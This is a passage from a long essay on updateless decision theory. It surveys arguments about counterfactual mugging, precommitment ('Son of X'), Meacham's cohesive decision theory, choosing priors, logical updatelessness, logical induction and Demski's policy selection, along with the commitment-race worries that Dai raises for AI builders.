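*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* lists more difficulties. Omega is no longer strictly honest if it tells a simulation that the coin landed tails. Simulating a mind in detail takes a lot of computation, especially if the mind is very powerful, and a rough simulation would probably answer differently from the original. Omega could also simulate an agent that reasons in the same way but has another goal. If the original wants paperclips and the simulation wants staples, Omega still learns how such an agent chooses, but neither agent has any interest in helping the other. This is mainly a problem for CDT. The agent also needs a rule for dividing its credence among the observers it might be, and some combinations of such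 rules with EDT or CDT lead to sure losses, as Beauty's did.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* objects that we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so a conscious agent would know that it is the original. But an accurate simulation would conclude just as confidently that it is the original.

The other objection is that a self-interested simulation would care about itself, not its original. This objection is harder to answer because the original would get the $10,000.

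### Committing from today

An updateful agent that wants to bind itself before the next coin flip cannot list every problem it may meet, so it makes a general commitment to act in each future problem as it would have committed to act if it had known about that problem today. This commitment turns the agent into Son of X. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* considers the step relatively unproblematic, because the agent can justify it with its present beliefs and goals, without already accepting updatelessness.

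In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth rejects very early priors because they contain too little knowledge to be trusted, and he defends a version of this view instead. He proposes Son of EDT, which uses everything it knows at the time to choose its later policy. It should succeed in the Newcomb-like problems it anticipated, and Wyeth thinks it reasonable to ask no more. He concedes that the theory is not clean, since EDT may modify itself repeatedly in increasingly arcane ways. But he suggests that decision theorists already do something similar when they use their knowledge of the actual world to work out which policy would make the best agent.

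Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) presents the idea to readers who find FDT absurd. Schmied distinguishes decision theory, which is about which choices are rational, from commitment theory, which is about how people should force their later selves to be irrational. He invites the reader to make a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Suppose a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who predicts people well will rescue her only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 in town. Once she is in town, she would rather keep the money. She pays because of her commitment, and the driver rescued her because he predicted that she would.

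Dai objected that this gives up the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out an account on which people should always do what is rational. Schmied answered that the framing was meant to ease conversation and that other LessWrong writers were closer to the truth. The commitment is also vague about dates. If it covers only what would have been good to promise from today, it amounts to Son of X. But Schmied also wants it to handle situations that nobody anticipated, by working out what the right commitment would have been. On that reading, the agent may have to set aside some of what it already knows.

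Philosophers have long studied related problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who plans to save for retirement but, at each chance to save, prefers one more small indulgence. A *sophisticated* chooser foresees this and plans around it, perhaps by locking her money away. Edward McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* describes a *resolute* chooser, who carries out her plan because she made it. She would pay in a mugging she had foreseen, without having rewritten herself.

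Son of X combines sophisticated and resolute choice. The parent agent is sophisticated because it expects that it would later refuse to pay and plans around that, and the agent it becomes behaves resolutely. Schwarz and MacAskill can welcome resoluteness if it is only an ability to commit oneself internally, but they have to reject the stronger claim that keeping to the plan is rational at the moment of paying. Resolute choice is also narrower than Son of X, because it covers only plans the agent has actually made. Son of X also keeps the plans it would have made when it committed, had it thought of the problem.

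### Agents and predictions that came too early

Suppose an agent is "born into" the mugging, with Omega already in front of it and the coin already showing tails. It never had a chance to commit, and becoming Son of X now would not help because its beliefs already rule out heads. According to both DiGiovanni and *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, the commitment argument gives this agent no reason to pay. It might still pay because it cares about the other branch or suspects that it is a simulation.

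An agent is "born into" a problem if the problem depends on something the agent already knew when it committed. This is more common than it sounds. Someone who commits at forty was born into every problem that depends on what she learned in her first forty years. Defenders of the view accept this, because an agent commits for the sake of later benefits, and committing can't bring any in a problem that depends on a coin the agent has already seen land.

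The order of events also matters if Omega makes its prediction before the agent commits. Suppose Omega examines the agent on Monday, the agent commits on Tuesday, and Omega tosses the coin on Wednesday. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for $100.

By Tuesday it is too late for a CDT agent's commitment to cause the prediction. Committing to pay in this mugging would cost it $50 on average for no reward, so it leaves such cases out. Son of CDT therefore refuses on Wednesday. An EDT agent can regard its commitment on Tuesday as evidence of what Omega found on Monday. If committing to pay raises its probability that Omega predicted payment by *d*, the commitment is worth

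> 0.5 × $10,000 × *d* − $50

more than a commitment to refuse. Son of EDT pays if *d* is above 1%.

Both agents are doing what their parents thought best on Tuesday, and the difference between them is permanent. If Omega recorded predictions for a thousand muggings on Monday, Son of CDT will refuse to pay in all of them, however late Omega asks for the money, and then pay in one whose prediction dates from Thursday. Schmied thinks that people can ignore this, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter. An agent whose code others could read before it committed could not assume the same.

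### Why that date?

Ann and Ben have the same values, and by Friday they share all their beliefs, including that a coin Omega tossed on Wednesday landed tails. Ann committed on Tuesday, and Ben commits on Friday. Every year, Omega asks each of them for $100 because of that one toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would instead have paid $10,000 each year to anyone it expected to pay on tails. Ann pays every year and Ben never does. More evidence won't make them act alike, because they already agree on the facts. They act differently only because Ann committed before the toss and Ben committed after learning the result.

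Dai raises the same difficulty within a single life, in an exchange below *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. Suppose DiGiovanni is not yet sure about updatelessness and resolves that, if he ever accepts it, he will adopt the prior he has today. If he later accepts it, he could equally reflect that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen, had he known of the idea. Dai asks why he should not correct this historical accident by acting as if he had made the resolution then.

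DiGiovanni replies that there is nothing to correct. A hypothetical predecessor might have wanted to bind him, but none did, and he chooses from his own perspective. He also doubts that it is safe to postpone a commitment and plan to use today's prior when making it later, because his later decisions may correlate much less with those of agents who are now in his position.

His reply is consistent, and promises work in much the same way, since two people with the same beliefs and values can owe different things because only one of them made a promise. But the reply will satisfy only those who think commitments matter solely for their future benefits. Anyone who thinks Ann is right to pay, and not merely bound to, still needs to explain why Ben would not be right to pay too.

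Committing early also carries a risk. Suppose a newly created agent learns that Omega's coin is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. Omega will toss the coin every day. On tails, Omega will ask for $100, and on heads, it will pay $10,000 if the agent would have paid every day with a two-tailed coin. An agent that immediately commits to paying expects to gain $4,950 a day. But if the coin is two-tailed, the agent will lose $36,500 a year forever, despite knowing since the first toss that no reward will come. An agent that examined the coin before committing would pay nothing.

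Wyeth replies that an agent should learn more before it modifies itself. He considers it unsafe to let a new agent modify itself unless someone can undo the damage and restart it, and he does not think EDT is to blame for that. Once the agent has matured, it may make only sensible changes. It may also need to do a lot of mathematics before it discovers that modifying itself is worthwhile, and it would know more by then.

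The newborn agent in the example, however, does not want to wait. If it looks at the coin first, it will refuse to pay on tails, and Omega will foresee this and pay nothing on heads. The agent therefore expects waiting to cost it $4,950 a day. Any delay would have to come from its limited abilities, a designer who withholds the tools it needs to commit, or a prior cautious enough to make early commitments look bad. Wyeth raises the last possibility but does not know whether anyone can construct such a prior.

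## Going back to the earliest or most ignorant prior

Ann pays Omega and Ben does not because only she committed before the toss. The most radical way to remove this difference is to have both choose their policies using a prior that precedes all their evidence. Any two agents who share that prior and the same values would then follow the same policy, regardless of when each first heard of updatelessness.

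Someone who finds Ben's refusal arbitrary will also find it hard to justify fixing Ann's prior at Tuesday. By then Ann had learned the results of many other coin flips, and if Omega came to collect on one of those, she would refuse for the same reason as Ben. Fixing her prior at birth would leave fewer such coins, but it might not eliminate them, since an agent can be created with built-in knowledge. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considered a program that does whatever its creator would have wanted, judged by the creator's beliefs at the time of writing it. A reader replied that if the creator also had a creator, the program should perhaps use that earlier agent's beliefs, because its decisions should not depend on which of its predecessors one labels "creators". In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth similarly describes the strongest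 form of updatelessness as going back as early as possible, even to before the agent existed, in case others reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it.

Starting later can also leave an agent poorer in every possible world. Suppose there are two possible histories, North and South, which the earliest prior makes equally likely. In each one, a predictor asks the agent for $100 and separately pays it $10,000 if it would have handed over the $100 in the other history. An agent that chooses from the earliest prior pays in both, and it ends up $9,900 ahead whichever history is real. An agent that fixes its prior only after learning that it lives in North gives South no weight, so it sees nothing to gain by paying. In South it would have reasoned the same way about North. It therefore refuses in both histories, and both predictors keep the $10,000. In counterfactual mugging, an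 agent that pays on tails really is $100 poorer for it, but here the payers come out ahead everywhere. (An EDT agent might pay without setting anything aside, if it took its choice as strong evidence of what it would have done in the other history. An agent that regards the other choice as settled needs the earlier prior.)

Dai's 2009 proposal reaches this extreme almost by construction. His agent cares about a list of programs, any of which might be the universe, and has a utility function over how they all run. If its preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, they reduce to a utility for each program's run and a weight on each program that acts like a probability. When the agent receives an observation, it looks for where these programs call its decision procedure with that input, then gives the answer that yields the highest utility across the whole collection.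 It can ignore programs that its answer does not affect, but it never sets their weights to zero, so it has no updated beliefs to undo. Dai suggested preferences over all mathematical structures as a default.

Dai did not supply the weights. He wrote that translating vague human preferences into exact ones over mathematical structures was an open problem. Observation could not reveal the right weights, since they are part of what the agent wants. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, he contrasts an AI, which would judge its decision theory by that same theory, with humans, who judge themselves by something mysterious called "normativity" or "philosophy". On this view, finding the right prior is a task for philosophy. By 2023, when he wrote *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he had mostly left decision theory for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is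 and how it can make progress.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) arrived at a similar rule from a dispute among academic philosophers. In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had described agents who do badly only because they cannot bind themselves. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve within two minutes, first a half, then a quarter and so on. The whole apple is worth one unit to her, and each piece is worth its share of that, but she loses 10 units if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Accepting any one piece never changes whether the total is finite or infinite, so she accepts them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had accepted none.

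Arntzenius and his co-authors did not count this against Eve's decision theory, because she would have stopped in time if she could have bound herself. Meacham replied that this amounts to saying she would have been all right in a different situation. People who cannot bind themselves also need advice, and some rules would keep them out of trouble.

His example is *cohesive decision theory*, under which an agent performs the act she would have bound herself to at the outset. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns an act to every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's credences, utilities and available acts at the time. The score of a strategy CS is

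> CoEU(CS) = Σ *ic*(*w* : CS) · *iu*(*w*),

summed over possible worlds *w*. Here *ic* stands for her initial credences, *iu* for her initial utilities, and *ic*(*w* : CS) for her initial credence in *w* on the supposition that she follows CS, which one can read causally or evidentially. She finds a strategy with the highest score and does what it prescribes for the problem in front of her. She needs no willpower or foresight, and unlike McClennen's resolute chooser she need not have made a plan. She still responds to evidence, because her current credences help determine which problem she is in. This is very close to UDT 1.1.

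"Initial" is harder to define. Using the agent's first actual credences seems arbitrary to Meacham, who asks why one should use the first and not the last. Those credences may also reflect too much knowledge. He describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's first credences already encode what is in the boxes, so even an EDT agent who can bind herself takes both. He prefers *ur-priors*, the credences an agent ought to have if she had no evidence. He credits Dennis Whitcomb with another option, which is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

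Because an agent may not know her initial credences, he also gives a rule that uses only her present state of mind:

> CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ *cr*(*ic*ᵢ) Σⱼ *ic*ᵢ(*w*ⱼ : CS) · *u*(*w*ⱼ).

Here *cr*(*ic*ᵢ) is her current credence that *ic*ᵢ was her initial credence function, and *u* gives her current utilities. Suppose she has seen Omega's coin land tails. She is 80% sure that her initial credence function gave heads a probability of 0.5 and 20% sure that it gave heads 0.001. Paying is worth 0.8 × $4,950 − 0.2 × $89.90, or about $3,942, so she pays. What she has learned about the coin does not reduce this figure, but an argument that changed her mind about her initial credence function could.

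Several people asked Meacham why it would be reasonable to act on credences one no longer holds. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by one's current credences, the question assumes the theory in dispute. If it means following cohesive decision theory, the agent is already being reasonable from her current perspective. He says the reason to believe a decision theory is that it gives intuitively correct advice, and admits that his own sometimes doesn't. Under its evidential version, an agent should leave the visible $1,000 behind in the transparent boxes problem. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar should also go there, even though she expects to start drinking once she arrives, because "go and don't drink" is the best strategy to have.

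The intuitive verdicts therefore don't clearly support going back to the earliest prior. Eve would avoid disaster with a prior fixed a minute before Satan's first offer, so her case shows only that using some earlier prior is useful.

### Caring about a world that is not there

An agent that pays on tails in counterfactual mugging does so for the sake of a branch it knows it is not in. If it had an earlier chance to commit, the familiar justification is that it would have committed to paying. Elias Schmied's *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) removes that chance by describing an AI that is created already facing a blackmail case like Schwarz's, in which Omega demands $100 and makes the threat only if it predicts that the AI will pay. If the AI could never have committed to refusing, why should it refuse now?

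Schmied thinks only a claim about what is real can answer this. Perhaps other branches exist, and by refusing, the AI ensures that its counterparts there escape blackmail. Perhaps refusing makes its own situation impossible, so that something else will have happened all along. Or perhaps the AI is the abstract computation that Omega consulted, and the physical machine is only one place where that computation's answer shows up. Schmied complains that defenders of FDT leave such claims unstated and then argue about the meaning of "rational". He exempts Nate Soares, who has granted that "you're flat-out metaphysically wrong" would be a valid objection to his position, whereas a complaint about violating Guaranteed Payoffs would not. Schmied is sympathetic to these ideas, and *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the sequence that includes the essay, goes on to argue that the metaphysics the theory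 needs is true.

If other possible worlds exist, seeing tails tells the agent only which of them it is in. The people in the heads world still gain or lose by its policy. Dai, replying to Schmied, wrote that setting observations aside fits very well with modal realism, the view that all possible worlds exist, since there is then no reason to give zero weight to a world merely because one has not observed it. (He did not think the same could be said for worlds in which mathematics comes out differently.)

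But the existence of other worlds is a reason to set aside only those facts that differ among the worlds that exist. Someone who believes that quantum events split the world, and that nothing exists outside the resulting branches, has this reason to set aside the result of a quantum coin toss, but not the laws of physics. To justify the most ignorant prior in this way, every world that the prior allows would have to be real. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe in a mathematical multiverse, and suspects that agents who cared about it would lose out locally to agents who cared only about this universe. Even someone who believes in the multiverse has to decide how much each world counts, and the fact that two worlds both exist does not make them count equally.

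The weights could instead measure how much the agent cares about each world. Dai's original post allows for this. He chose all mathematical structures as the default because they might all exist *or* because we might have direct preferences about them even if they don't physically exist. On this reading, an agent that learns the coin fell tails has no more reason to stop caring about the heads world than a person has to stop caring about a friend who moves abroad. This explains why an agent would keep its prior whatever it sees, since people do not usually think that evidence about where they are should change their basic concerns.

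Treating the weights as expressions of concern also weakens the case against Ben. He can say that he cares only about the world where the coin fell tails, and this involves no error about the coin. He may live in that world by accident, but many attachments arise by accident, and few would call a mother irrational for loving the child she happened to have. An advocate of the earliest prior then has to persuade Ben that he does care about the heads world, or that he should, which requires an argument about values rather than consistency.

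The remaining possibility is to prefer the policy that would have been best without believing that the other worlds are real. Schmied grants that this is technically possible but calls it a formal trick, because nobody cares about something they do not on some level believe is real. That seems hasty. A poker player who rolls a die to decide whether to fold will fold on the rolls she assigned to folding, even if raising would earn more on this hand, and she need not imagine that the other rolls happened anywhere. Admittedly, she expects to play again against people who study her habits. To fold in the last hand anyone would ever play, she would need some attachment to the strategy itself. A person could have such an attachment and act on it without inconsistency, but that gives no reason to anyone who lacks it.

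Paul Christiano, whom Schmied quotes, is less certain. He does not know whether he is thinking about worlds that don't exist, or whether he doesn't exist and someone in a real world is thinking about him. An agent with that doubt could gain by paying even if it cares only about the real world. But it would have to keep doubting whatever it saw, and most people regard their own experience as excellent evidence that they exist.

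### Setting aside one's values

Meacham's rule for CoEU scores strategies by the agent's initial utilities, while his rule for CoEU₂ uses her current ones. Elsewhere in the paper, he describes an agent who begins by valuing only the happiness of sentient beings and ends up valuing only money. Under CoEU, she keeps promoting happiness after she has stopped caring about it. Under CoEU₂, she pursues money, though with the credences of someone who has seen no evidence.

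That second combination is hard to defend on the grounds that drove the agent back to ignorance. If Ann should not favour the world she happened to observe, it is unclear why she should favour the values she happened to acquire, since her upbringing produced both. The agent would have gone back so far that it did not know who or where it was, yet it would still know exactly what it wanted. Christiano once suggested, as one option for UDT, going back to being mostly ignorant of one's own values.

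Such an agent still needs values by which to score its policies. It could choose a policy that responds to its later values as well as its later evidence, but then it has to weigh what one possible self wants against what another wants, and there is no standard way to do this. Some writers accept this and treat the choice as a bargain. The agent could instead use its earlier values, including its earlier opinions about how values ought to change, but then a self that knew almost nothing might direct its successor to want something else. Or it could treat every lesson about its values as one more observation, which requires it to fix a rule for learning values before it has learned any. For credences, there is a tradition of asking what a person with no evidence ought to believe. It is much less clear what such a person ought to want, and the first preferences people actually have, mostly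 for warmth and milk, offer little guidance.

Self-centred values raise a sharper problem. In a comment on *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai imagines a selfish person who is about to be copied. After the copying, one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the person prefers that it choose the 2 units for the other. If he is equally likely to become either copy, that option gives him 1 unit in expectation, while the alternative gives him half a unit. But the copy that chooses will be as selfish as he was, so it will take the 1 unit for itself. The original would therefore like to modify himself, which means his values are not reflectively consistent.

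Dai considers three designs for a selfish agent. The first cares about its own perceptions. The second starts out caring about everybody and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. Both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and both would want to change themselves. The third is stable because its goals include a detailed description of itself from the beginning, but humans are not born with such a description. A reader suggested that a brain needs only a pointer to itself, as a computer's memory can hold an address without describing what is stored there. But when someone copies the brain, the pointer in each copy refers to a different person, and the copies disagree again.

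A selfish agent could freeze its values as they are now, or it could decide that letting observations change them was a mistake and return to earlier ones. Dai points out that an agent that returns to the values it had before its first observation is no longer selfish. He does not say which course is right, and allows that one might even keep an unstable decision theory to avoid becoming too alien. People who already favour strict impartiality may welcome the complete rewind, but others would lose their special concern for themselves by adopting a proposal about how to handle evidence.

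Suppose, then, that the agent keeps its values and sets aside only its beliefs. An agent wants to help the village it comes from, and the earliest prior gives a 99% chance that this is Upham and a 1% chance that it is Downham. A predictor in Upham will add 1 unit to that village's harvest if the agent, were it from Downham, would destroy Downham's harvest of 10 units. The policy of destroying it is worth

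> 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89,

so an agent from Downham burns the crops of the only village it was ever meant to help.

The obvious repair is to let the agent update only on information about what its goal refers to, but this requires separating beliefs from goals, and an agent's choices don't determine where that line falls. Each world contributes its probability times its utility to a policy's score, so raising the probability and lowering the utility by the same factor changes no decision. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that thinks heads is 50% likely and values money equally in both branches ranks the policies the same way as an agent that thinks heads is 10% likely and values money nine times as much in the heads branch. Telling both to restore their early beliefs and keep their values could make them act differently. If Dai is right that the prior is part of an agent's preferences,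 there may be no fact about which description is correct.

### Errors that evidence cannot repair

Wyeth calls priors that capture nothing about reality "just mistaken beliefs". An ordinary Bayesian can start with a poor prior because evidence usually corrects it, and Wyeth expects people with reasonable priors to agree eventually. But an agent that chooses from a time before it existed knows only what it can work out by pure reason, and what it learns later does not change the prior it uses to rank policies. He compares the idea to classical rationalism and says he would not build a robot that way.

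The objection needs some care, since an updateless agent's policy can still respond to evidence, as it did with Dai's urn. But the rate at which the agent trades losses in one world for gains in another never changes. Suppose its earliest prior gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a bizarre world whose ruler pays $1,000,000 for every $100 the agent would burn in an ordinary world. Burning $100 then has an expected gain of about $900. If each day's observations halve the odds of the bizarre world, an agent that updates but otherwise reasons in the same way will stop burning money after four days, when the probability falls below 1 in 10,000. The updateless agent will still be burning money a century later, even though it can accurately predict the next day's weather in the ordinary world.

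This agent is doing the right thing by the standard of its prior. A defender who takes the prior to measure how much the agent cares about each world can add that the agent has no false belief to correct. But that defence works only if the agent really cares that much about the bizarre world, and an arbitrary number in a newborn's prior is poor evidence that it does. Wyeth reports that Garrabrant sees a close analogy with aligning an AI with human wishes, except that the two parties are an agent's past and current selves; here the past self, which knows less, directs the current one.

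The usual reply is that a reasonable prior gives absurd worlds very little weight. A discussion below *In defense of open minded UDT* considers this reply for a world run by lizards, along with the possibility that bounded utilities would limit what the lizards can offer. If that world has a probability of one in a billion, burning $100 has an expected return of only a tenth of a cent. But the reply still has to explain why one in a billion is more reasonable than one in a thousand.

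The natural answer is that we know the world does not work like that, but a prior that includes this knowledge is not the earliest one. It favors the observed world, which going back was supposed to prevent. An advocate who accepts this prior needs to explain why it may include some of the evidence but not the result of Omega's coin.

Simplicity looks more promising, because one can judge it without observing anything. Wyeth mentions the universal distribution as a possible source of objective priors. It roughly halves a world's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that generates that world. However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. If a change of language shortens the program for one hypothesis by 10 bits relative to its rival, the odds between them shift by a factor of 1,024. That would turn odds of 1 to 999 on heads into roughly even odds, and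 an agent that would have refused to pay Omega would now pay. An ordinary learner can undo the shift with ten bits of evidence, but an updateless agent keeps it permanently. Simplicity also does not reliably stop huge rewards from dominating a decision, because 20 extra bits cut a world's weight only about a millionfold and a short program can specify a reward far larger than a million.

The same choice arises for Meacham's ur-priors. He notes that objective Bayesians think all agents share a single ur-prior, while subjective Bayesians think different agents can have different ones. If the objective Bayesians are right, "reasonable" refers to one definite prior, but the advocate of complete ignorance still has to find it. Meacham's rule for CoEU₂ would let her use her current opinions about which prior that is and revise them as she hears better arguments, but it would not let her revise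 the ur-prior itself based on what she observes. If the subjective Bayesians are right, two agents can go all the way back to their ur-priors, agree on every fact and want the same things, and still disagree about whether to give Omega the $100.

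## How much mathematics to set aside

An agent that goes back to a prior without evidence sets aside what it has observed, but an agent can also learn things by thinking. Suppose Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi, with even counting as tails and odd as heads. An agent that has never calculated the digit has no reason to favour either parity, so paying seems to be worth the usual $4,950. Suppose the digit is even, and Omega asks for the money.

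Unlike the result of a coin flip, the trillionth digit of pi could not have been different. Under ordinary probability theory, an agent that accepts the axioms of arithmetic must assign a probability of one to everything that follows from them. Even before seeing any evidence, the agent therefore rules out an odd digit, so paying has an expected value of −$100. An agent that wants to pay has to set aside mathematical facts as well as observed ones, which researchers call *logical updatelessness*.

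The agent can't set aside all of mathematics, since it needs arithmetic to calculate the $4,950. Martín Soto describes the trade-off in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Knowing the digit might help the agent understand mathematics better and so pursue its goals in situations it can't foresee. But if it lets its choices depend on the digit, it loses the benefit of having one policy for both parities. The same trade-off arises for the hundredth digit, the tenth, and Fermat's Last Theorem.

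A designer can keep the result of a coin toss out of the agent's calculations by not reporting it. This does not work with a digit of pi, because the agent may calculate the digit while working out which policy is best.

### A weak agent instructs a stronger one

Scott Garrabrant's solution is to give the part of the agent that chooses its policy a small, fixed amount of computation. This part can use anything it works out within that limit. It treats the results of longer computations as future observations and chooses a rule for acting on them. If it can compute a few thousand digits of pi but not a trillion, it will calculate that paying is worth $4,950 and adopt the rule of paying Omega whatever the digit is. With more computing power, the agent can later calculate the digit and use it for other purposes, but it still pays.

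Such a rule can be a single program rather than a long list of inputs and outputs. The inputs are results of computations, so the program can work them out and respond to them. Choosing a policy then means choosing which program a stronger version of oneself will run. Garrabrant points out that an agent that can rewrite itself, and whose computing power grows over time, does this when it turns itself into Son of X. The logically updateless version of EDT would then be Son of EDT, and that of CDT would be Son of CDT. His definition doesn't specify which of these theories the weak agent should use to make its choice.

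If he is right, two agents that commit on the same day could treat Omega differently because one had a faster processor. This difference would be arbitrary, like the one between Ann and Ben.

Garrabrant insists that the limit has to be on computation, not on which axioms the agent accepts. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes his attempt at the alternative, in which the agent is unsure which mathematical theory is true. The attempt fails because a strong enough reasoner's probabilities already reflect the digits of pi, even if it doesn't know which axioms hold.

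### Choosing early and acting late

To choose well, the weak agent needs sensible opinions about calculations it has not finished. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities as it runs. The paper explains the probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of one half. The traders are programs that look for patterns in the prices and in what has been proved so far. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices from which no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If no quick method predicts whether distant digits are even or odd, the price of "the trillionth digit is even" should settle near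 50 cents until someone has the computing power to calculate that digit.

This standard is weaker than the usual one for rational belief, which says that no bookmaker should be able to offer an agent bets that together guarantee a loss. As Demski and colleagues explain, the usual standard assumes that the bookmaker knows only what the agent knows. But when some conclusions merely take longer to reach than others, it is unclear what counts as an agent's knowledge, so a logical inductor only has to be hard to exploit, and it needs time to get there. Its early prices can be almost anything, which makes them a terrible prior.

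Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) turns Garrabrant's idea into a procedure. Write P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on for the inductor's successive belief states, and let *n* be the stage it has reached when the agent acts. A policy is now a program that takes the whole of P*ₙ* as its input and returns an act. The agent stops at a much earlier stage, *f*(*n*), and uses the beliefs it has there to find

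> the policy *p*\* that maximizes E*_f_*₍*ₙ*₎[*U* | *p*], and then performs *p*\*(P*ₙ*).

If *f* is the logarithm to base 2, an agent that acts at stage one million will have chosen its policy at about stage 20. It also occasionally picks a policy at random to learn what untried policies lead to. The set of policies it considers grows slowly with *n*, because if it grew faster, the agent might keep choosing policies whose value it had overestimated.

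In the mugging with pi, this agent pays as long as the digit is too hard to compute by stage *f*(*n*).

Policy selection also deals with a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the predictor is weaker than the agent. She reasons only up to stage *g*(*n*), which is lower than *n*, and puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if she is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box. By stage *n*, the agent can reproduce her reasoning and knows whether the box is full. If it acts on this knowledge, it takes both boxes, since nothing can change their contents. The predictor can't follow all of the agent's reasoning, but she has learned how such agents behave, so she leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets only $1,000.

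An agent that selects its policy early does better, provided that *f*(*n*) is well below *g*(*n*). When it chooses, it does not yet know what she will predict, but it expects her to reproduce its choice and respond to it. It therefore adopts the policy of taking only the closed box, and it gets the million. (It could gain almost $50 more on average by taking both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time, which would keep her confidence above 95%.)

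Suppose the agent acts at stage 1,000,000 and the predictor stops at stage 10,000. Choosing a policy at stage 100 should work. Stage 100,000 is too late, because the agent already knows the prediction and the predictor could not have followed its choice. But stage 100 is too late for a predictor that stops at stage 50, so the agent can't pick a stage that is early enough for every predictor and still late enough for its beliefs to make sense.

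In another of Demski's cases, there may be no stage early enough for the agent to choose its policy. Someone builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it other goals. She examines its code and runs it only if she can predict that it will plant them anyway. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Policy selection makes it plant the flowers if it has not yet worked out whether it exists when it chooses. But if it starts with sense data or with axioms that describe it, it knows from the beginning that it exists.

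Setting aside more mathematics does not always help, either. In a problem called Troll Bridge, staying put is worth 5 and crossing a bridge safely is worth 10. If the agent crosses as a random experiment, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets nothing. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing is worth nothing. It would then never cross deliberately, so any crossing would be an experiment. The troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would be worth nothing. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can prove the statement itself, so the agent concludes that it should never cross. Making *f* grow slowly only delays this conclusion, because the agent will eventually find the proof if *f* keeps growing. Demski sketches this argument, and Paul Christiano doubted in a comment that it works.

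### How early is early enough

Demski has asked how many primality tests an agent should run before deciding whether to pay in a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if a certain number just below 10¹⁰⁰ is not prime, and pays $10,000 if it is prime and the agent would have paid when asked. Paying is worthwhile if the chance that the number is prime is above 1/101. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, but each simple test changes the odds.

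| What the agent has worked out when it chooses | Chance of a prime | Value of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number's size | 0.43% | −$56 | refuse |
| It is odd | 0.87% | −$12 | refuse |
| It is also not divisible by 3 | 1.30% | +$32 | pay |
| It is also not divisible by 5 | 1.63% | +$64 | pay |
| It is divisible by 7 | 0% | −$100 | refuse |

All these agents reason correctly from what they have worked out, and nothing about prime numbers makes one row the right place to stop.

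Demski acknowledges that policy selection does not solve this problem. He calls it a dirty trick that works only if someone chooses *f* carefully. With a slower-growing *f*, the agent pays in muggings with easier mathematical coins, but it also takes crazier possibilities seriously and learns good policies more slowly. In the closing sections of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he writes that each level of computing power gives a different picture of the same decision problem, and that none stands out as correct.

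Wei Dai had proposed a similar design, UDT2, in 2011, and he sees a dilemma in deciding how long the initial process should run. If it runs too briefly, its mathematical probabilities may be so noisy that it makes a terrible decision. If it runs too long, it may learn facts that leave it worse off in *acausal bargaining*, in which agents that cannot communicate reach terms by reasoning about one another. For example, an agent that works out that its counterpart has committed to taking a large share may then do best by accepting the small one.

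The problem would be worse if several builders were making AI systems. Each has a reason to give its system's initial process less time than would otherwise be best, so that the system commits sooner and the other systems have to adapt once they work this out. Each also wants its system to commit before it can learn of the others' commitments. If one builder cuts the time, its rivals have a reason to cut theirs further, and all the systems end up committed to policies chosen in greater ignorance than any builder wanted. (Agents can also race to commit where no mathematics is involved.) Dai said he would like to avoid this arms race but did not know how, and he was sympathetic to the view that there may be a better approach than UDT to the problems it addresses.

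Garrabrant replied that we can make progress while leaving the choice open. He would treat the stage of the inductor at which the agent chooses as a parameter, and try to prove that, if the parameter is high enough, the agent does well on sufficiently distant problems. He said this might show what a solution to Dai's problem would give us, but did not claim that it solves the problem. The research plan is reasonable, but no particular agent could use such a theorem to decide whether to stop at stage 20 or stage 20 million. The theorem would also have little bearing on the race, in which builders gain by stopping before their systems' beliefs are good.

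The agent could choose *f* for itself. Richard Ngo suggested that it use its beliefs at stage *f*(*f*(*n*)) to decide how to use those at stage *f*(*n*), and then use those to decide how to use its beliefs at stage *n*. Soto replied that extra layers give the agent more protection against learning the wrong things too soon, but also leave the first decision to an even more ignorant version of the agent. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent can identify the information it should ignore only if it has already thought about that information or is lucky in its prior. There might still be a good solution for particular priors, such as those of humans. Demski would also prefer to follow human intuitions about what to set aside. An AI that sets aside too much could end up serving beings we don't think exist, and one that sets aside too little could miss chances to cooperate.

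### Gains that cost nothing in any branch

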